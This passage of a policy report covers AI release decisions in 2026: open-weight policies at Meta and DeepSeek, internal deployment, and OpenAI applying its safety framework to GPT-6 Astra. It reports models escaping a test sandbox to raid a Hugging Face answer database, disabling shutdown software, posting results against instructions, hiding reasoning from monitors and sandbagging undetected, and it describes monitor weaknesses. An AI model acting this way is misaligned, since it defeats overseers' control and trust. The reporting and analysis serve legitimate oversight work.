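Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights until 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark only as a hosted product. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. Meta said it ran extensive safety evaluations before the launch because the model was capable in scientific fields with both peaceful and harmful uses. Those capabilities would be a reason to withhold the weights, but Meta also had a commercial reason. Its Llama models had fallen behind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

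Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that he promised on the day of the closed launch that the Muse family would include new open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that in August Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Muse Spark Open appeared on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after that second promise.

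Three days earlier, Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. It claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model to date, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Meta therefore seems to have adopted the same approach as OpenAI, which sells access to its strongest models and publishes weaker ones.

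Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model had passed release criteria based on the company's safety framework. The criteria matter more than the training, which fine-tuning can undo, provided that Meta publishes both the criteria and the results. *Beyond the Binary* noted that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced series of open models at the time without any public assessment against its own framework.

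### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's reputation rests on open weights, so it was notable that in early December 2026 it published conditions under which it would withhold them. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the document's title, which translates as "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | How capable the model is | Condition for publishing its weights |
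|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval and tests without safeguards; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless it documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

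The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after precautions. DeepSeek assigns the tier separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is unremarkable overall could be L1 in biology but L3 in hacking. Assigning separate tiers is sensible because an attacker needs only one ability.

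TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. These tests show how the bare model behaves, but not what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss.

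DeepSeek also approves models for its website and API separately from publication, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it never releases. According to Exame (2026), the company wrote that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to. It has not said that it will withhold any particular model's weights. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show the required margin, it can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

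The L1 rule is a simple form of marginal-risk reasoning. If people can already download a stronger model, releasing a weaker one probably adds little risk. But a model's tier depends on what other companies have released, so it can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model and Moonshot then publishes a stronger one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1, which is reasonable because an attacker would now choose Moonshot's.

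The drop from L3 to L2 is harder to justify when it happens because a closed developer has improved its own model. Attackers can't download the closed model, so DeepSeek's weights remain just as useful to them. DeepSeek would still have to compare its own model with its red lines, but it would no longer face the presumption against publishing. The protection would then depend on the red lines, which DeepSeek says rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage.

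DeepSeek also has to know where the frontier is, but the strongest hacking models are available only to approved users, and Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from its services. DeepSeek will probably have to rely on published scores and tests by others.

### Who checks DeepSeek

DeepSeek appears to assess its own models, though news reports differ on how. Inc. Russia says an internal ethics committee must approve L2 models, while Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* says cybersecurity experts will assess the risk and whether DeepSeek can publish the weights. Neither report describes an outside body that could overrule the company. DeepSeek must record the safety margin for an L3 model, but only internally.

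DeepSeek's history is a reason to want more than its new policy offers. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested v3.2's safety before releasing it in December 2025. The new policy is a clear improvement on that, if DeepSeek follows it.

Outsiders can do some of the safety testing. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 without money or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems on several tests. However, when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so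 it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun tested the service behind DeepSeek's public API, not the bare weights. DeepSeek can also publish without approval from an outside group. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, runs safety assessments that could become a stronger check. Companies register their models for testing, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participation is voluntary, so companies can choose not to be tested.

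The Chinese government could forbid an open-weight release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM 5.2, since they allowed all three releases. That is a fair guess, but allowing them doesn't show that anyone in government had tested the models thoroughly.

### What other Chinese developers disclose

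Alibaba and Tencent have released some advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than using tiers as DeepSeek does. This can be a better safeguard for open weights than training a model to refuse, because a model trained to refuse still has the ability, while anyone who wants a missing ability has to teach it to the model. The protection depends on how much of the ability remains and how easily fine-tuning can restore it, so a developer's claim to have reduced it is weak evidence without test results.

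Chinese developers have published few such results. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It searched model documentation, launch notes and technical reports, and found a specific safety-test result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. The companies had published results by launch for only nine of those 31. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) credits Reuters with reporting the widely quoted 3.6% figure.

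SemiAnalysis used a strict method. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe, and it did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that published a thorough report on one model and also released nine smaller versions would score one out of ten. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the percentages to rank companies, and it noted that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. There was no equivalent count for American companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, so the figure can't show whether the Chinese record is worse, or by how much.

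SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with published tests of its dangerous abilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on how one counts small versions. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models in the world, two months before the review ended. Anyone with the hardware could run it, but there was no full set of public results on whether it was dangerous.

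### Irreversibility and the benefits of openness

Developers cannot reverse a mistaken decision to publish weights, so the benefits have to justify the risk. They probably do for most models. Researchers can study an open model's internals and repeat experiments on exactly the same version. Some of this work also makes closed models safer, because the same methods work on them.

Open weights can also protect privacy. Some American companies worry that using a Chinese model means sending data to China. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the important question is who owns and operates the server. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines doesn't have to send Moonshot any data, though it still has to decide whether to trust the model's answers.

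Open weights can also lower prices, mostly because several hosts can compete to offer the same model. Mistral reduced this benefit when it required hosts of Large 4 to buy a licence. The wider economic gain is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight models and relied on estimates for related fields, such as a forecast that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% of national GDPs in the long run. That forecast may be a poor guide to models that need fourteen processors, because anyone can use open-source software on a cheap laptop.

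Resilience became a more convincing argument for open weights after the American directive of June 2026, which could not have disabled models that people had already downloaded. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that the Chinese government values open weights partly for this reason, since its officials, banks and armed forces can run them offline on classified data. The same independence protects hospitals from a supplier's decisions, but it also lets criminals avoid bans.

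A developer can start with hosted access and publish the weights later, as Mistral did after 23 days and Meta after about six months, but it can't take them back once they are public. Waiting delays these benefits for researchers and customers, but it gives the developer and outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities while the model can still be withdrawn. It also gives defenders time to repair some of the flaws the model finds. Waiting achieves little if the model is much less capable than the strongest open ones. If a model would give the public a substantially new ability to hack or to make biological weapons, the developer should have to show that the danger is acceptable before publishing the weights, because nobody can correct the decision afterwards.

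## Models kept for internal use

A developer that delays releasing a model can still use it internally. Its engineers write code and its researchers run experiments with the model, and customers may not learn for months that it exists. Internal use is still deployment, because the model does real work, often with access to the company's code and messages, and its mistakes can affect people outside the company.

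### Why a developer keeps a model to itself

Developers first keep every hosted model inside the company, because they have to test it before deciding whether to release it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public version's guardrails, so that researchers can see what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a dishonest employee could do a great deal of damage with such a version.

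Internal models also speed up the developer's own work. According to Transformer, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. Some of this code helps to train the next model, so a developer that keeps its best model internal also denies its rivals that advantage. But a faulty model could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards the wrong experiment, and they might not notice because they don't know the right answer beforehand.

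A developer could earn money from what a model produces, such as a drug design, without selling access to the model. So far, though, the best-known results from unreleased models are mathematical proofs, which bring prestige but little direct revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to have no product before superintelligence, is an extreme case of a company that keeps its models for internal use.

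The last reason to keep a model internal is that releasing it may be dangerous. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites as a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model stops criminals from signing up to use it, but the company's own staff may still be running it. OpenAI had been stricter with the original Astra. In August it paused internal work on that model until it could move it to more secure systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

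### What unreleased models have produced

Outsiders can best judge what these models can do from their mathematical results, because they can check a proof without access to the model that found it. OpenAI says one of its unreleased models disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. In September the company claimed a solution to the more famous Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

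OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents on the problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many people find the result credible, though it has not yet been formally recognised. Credit for the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route that he and another mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had been following with the help of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Outsiders can check the proof, but they would need OpenAI's records to determine whether it used that research.

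On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. His announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), but Mills (2026), in the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, identifies it as an unreleased "research" version. As recently as August, Anthropic had said that Claude was working on the hypothesis but that the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

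Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly, since a valid proof of a misstated hypothesis would be worthless. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that this is as close to confirmation as anyone can get for now, because the proof is far too long for anyone to read.

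Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof, and Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics around it. The Clay Institute has not awarded its prize. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the institute first requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Developers choose which results to show and when. Alpöge consulted Anthropic's chief executive about announcing the proof and published it the day after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The timing doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. But a proof is much easier to check than most of what an internal model does, and it doesn't show how the model behaves when it has access to a company's network.

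### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and of a more capable, unreleased model. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had just gone on public sale, but customers could not use the versions without guardrails.

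OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

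OpenAI paused some of its frontier work that could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced stricter isolation, continuous security testing and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". His claim is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the incident itself is not in dispute.

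The incident shows that a model can harm another company before its developer releases it to anyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people on the ground. The incident does not show that internal models are generally more dangerous than public ones, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test.

In July OpenAI also disclosed an earlier case with a milder outcome. The model behind the Erdős result ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is the long-running model that OpenAI later withdrew from its staff, improved and restored (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). According to Transformer, the public didn't hear about the incident for at least ten weeks, and OpenAI meanwhile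 celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November OpenAI described how it now manages risk as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

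In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. It doesn't yet trust a new model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developer and users intend), so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. The company says it should train frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox.

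At the second stage, employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, OpenAI's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI has to relax the isolation because the model needs to reach the code to help improve it. The company therefore depends more on alignment, technical limits built into its systems and real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to get around security limits or send confidential data outside the company.

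External deployment gives people and organisations outside the company access to the model. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as access widens, because OpenAI can no longer rely on isolating the model. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in all internal deployments where the model can use tools.

This is stricter about internal use than the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under that version, a model that reached the High threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, but only a model that reached the more dangerous Critical threshold also needed them during development. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

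The new arrangements have two weak points. The first is isolation, which failed again on 20 September when a model in training got limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The second is that someone must notice a problem before using the control room OpenAI has since built, which can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds.

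Detecting misbehaviour depends on monitoring, which OpenAI says works better when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. Sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. If the sources are right, OpenAI is losing one of its main protections just as it gives models access to its own systems. OpenAI's reviews are also internal. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them.

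### The argument over releasing future models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described the debate. Some people want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Another proposal is to sell products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or business software, without giving customers the underlying model. Others think the companies should stop training new models.

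Keeping models internal would stop customers from misusing them, but it would not help prevent another Hugging Face incident. It would also leave the strongest models with a few companies, which raises the separate problem of what those companies could do with them. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. It also said that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

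Offering a model only through narrow products would let the public benefit from it while reducing opportunities for misuse. Anthropic already does something similar with its code scanner, Claude Security. The full model would still run inside the company, however, and could misbehave there. Only ending training would prevent companies from creating more dangerous models, and they would still have their existing ones.

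OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The statement left open whether OpenAI might stop releasing frontier models. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence should become relative to people, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. These proposals would limit what developers build, so they would apply to internal models as well as released ones.

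The news story draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot, but readers can't tell how many worked at each company, how senior they were or whether they had used the models. Some were outside the companies. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the story is weak evidence of how common the view is. It is better evidence that there is a serious debate, because both companies have publicly acknowledged holding back or delaying models. The sources disagreed about whether the control problems can be fixed.

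### What outsiders can see

Well before these incidents, Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether AI models deceive people, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would use their most capable systems internally first, where outsiders can see little of them. A company that automated its own research with these systems might lose control of one, or gain a great deal of power, before anyone outside noticed. Apollo recommended that companies cover internal use in their safety frameworks and share some information about it with governments.

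California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly to a state office on the risks of internal use, but the reports are not public and the law sets no minimum standard for them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to the policy researcher Mackenzie Arnold, cited in Transformer, the Hugging Face incident apparently would not have been reportable under any of the three.

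The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to run technical controls, set up an internal team to check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company never releases. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing.

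Outside researchers can find real problems when given access. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to say what was missing.

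### The access Altman pledged and the access OpenAI gave

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four groups:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
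| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | One training run; a second study awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

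Depending on the study, OpenAI will share unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, source code and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Access to people is much narrower. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They may also have to check with OpenAI before asking an employee about a worrying test result, which a colleague could do over lunch. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. None of the assessors can read the company's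 Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. AI companies worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason to limit some access. The agreements are useful, but they do not fulfil Altman's pledge, which did not include these limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study is less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

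Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Zvi notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They are in a dispute with the company and so are not neutral, but they know how it works and where an assessor would need to look.

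Altman had matched a pledge by Anthropic, but in mid-November Boise State Public Radio still described Anthropic's programme only as something the company had said it would set up, and gave no terms to compare with OpenAI's. Zvi points out that none of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is an important omission.

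## How safety commitments decide a release

OpenAI's safety framework is a published set of rules that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections it needs. It contains most of the commitments that OpenAI's outside assessors are not assigned to check. Other developers have similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these documents tend to share, including conditions for halting development, tests designed not to understate a model's abilities, some internal and outside oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

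A safety framework lets a company decide what it will do about a bad test result before it has a finished model and a launch date. A framework that leaves the hard decisions until then is much less useful.

### From a possible harm to a decision

For its releases in autumn 2026, OpenAI applied the thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to such a harm, OpenAI can measure it, people could not have done the same thing with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

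OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. A model's ability to undermine its own safeguards may be a serious danger, but it has no threshold because OpenAI put it on a separate research list for capabilities that the company can't yet measure rigorously or that do harm only indirectly.

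Each of the three areas has two thresholds:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
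| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any person, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If the model reaches High for hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what they are.

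OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and sets in advance a score that would indicate danger. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The company then makes the final determination using all the evidence it has, including the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment this involves. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the danger score was 80%. Astra scored 63% if its refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes, and OpenAI cautiously used the higher figure. For three newer tests of whether a model could help design something like a new pathogen, the company acknowledged that it was difficult to say what score should cause alarm. It chose the scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

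OpenAI then chooses safeguards against people misusing the model and the model doing harm on its own. For misuse, it can argue that the model resists attempts to make it help, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework doesn't define that phrase with a number, so this step depends on judgement more than any other.

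The group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may advise the group, but the framework gives no one outside OpenAI the power to stop a release. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons, redacting where it thinks necessary.

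### Lenient numbers at xAI

The framework that xAI (2025) published covers some of the same dangers quite differently:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Malicious use, mainly weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure; loss of control |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | For malicious use, over 100 deaths or $1 billion |
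| What triggers a restriction | Reaching the High or Critical threshold | Answering 5% or more of restricted biology and chemistry questions, or being dishonest in half or more of the cases on an honesty test |
| Internal use | Covered at Critical, and partly at High | The two numerical limits apply to deployment; xAI may report how much of its code its models write |
| Who is responsible | The chief executive or a designate decides; a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it | xAI assigns "risk owners" to deal with each risk |
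| What outsiders can verify | Published results and reasons, sometimes redacted; outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted | Whatever xAI decides to publish; others can repeat the tests that are public |

xAI's limits are easier to check than OpenAI's, because they are numbers. But they are also lenient. The honesty test, called MASK, compares what a model answers when someone asks it neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The threshold for restricted questions is much stricter, and there xAI also uses filters that look for specific steps in making a weapon.

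xAI relied mainly on training its models to refuse hacking requests, citing outside tests that found them less capable at hacking than a human professional. That was reasonable for the models of 2025 but would not be for a stronger Grok, and xAI promised to reassess the risk with future releases.

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that Meta's framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks, and that its practice of writing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards is similar to Anthropic's. But developers can write a good procedure without applying it, as Meta showed in 2025 when it released open models without a public assessment.

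### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

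On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The system card warns that this score may be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

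OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a similar test on an operating system, it gained full control within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

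Irregular, an outside testing company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had shown this for one browser and one operating system, and an outside tester had found limits, so the company could have argued for staying at High. It chose the stricter reading, which is to its credit. But by September that choice required little more of the company, because it had already delayed the model and strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra two days later.

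### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI could still release Astra to the public after it reached Critical, as long as the safeguards were good enough. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model is given very hard tasks and has an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. For customers' tasks that use tools, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop Astra if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

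OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later. Everyone else could use Astra to write code or run office tasks, but with refusals and filters meant to block advanced hacking.

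OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the model has more control over it and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It did these things on instruction, and in ordinary tests it broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor. But a framework based on thresholds works only if the developer can find out what a model can do. If a model could hide an ability and had some reason to, the developer might wrongly conclude that it was below a threshold.

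Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that not observing failures does not show Astra is reliable in other settings, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what can be concluded from the results. The original card should have included this warning.

In October OpenAI released its next Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and through its API, with the protections built for Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that its price of $1 per million input tokens was half that of GPT-5.6 Terra, and that OpenAI's own example of a suitable job was reading invoices. In less than three months, the company had gone from treating Critical hacking ability as a reason to pause work to selling a model with that rating for routine bookkeeping. This is defensible if the safeguards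 hold, but a cheap and widely available model gives attackers many more chances to test them.

### Whether OpenAI kept to its own rules

The published documents partly show how OpenAI applied its framework to Astra. OpenAI disclosed the tests, the designation and its reasons, as it had promised, but it is less clear whether it followed two other rules.

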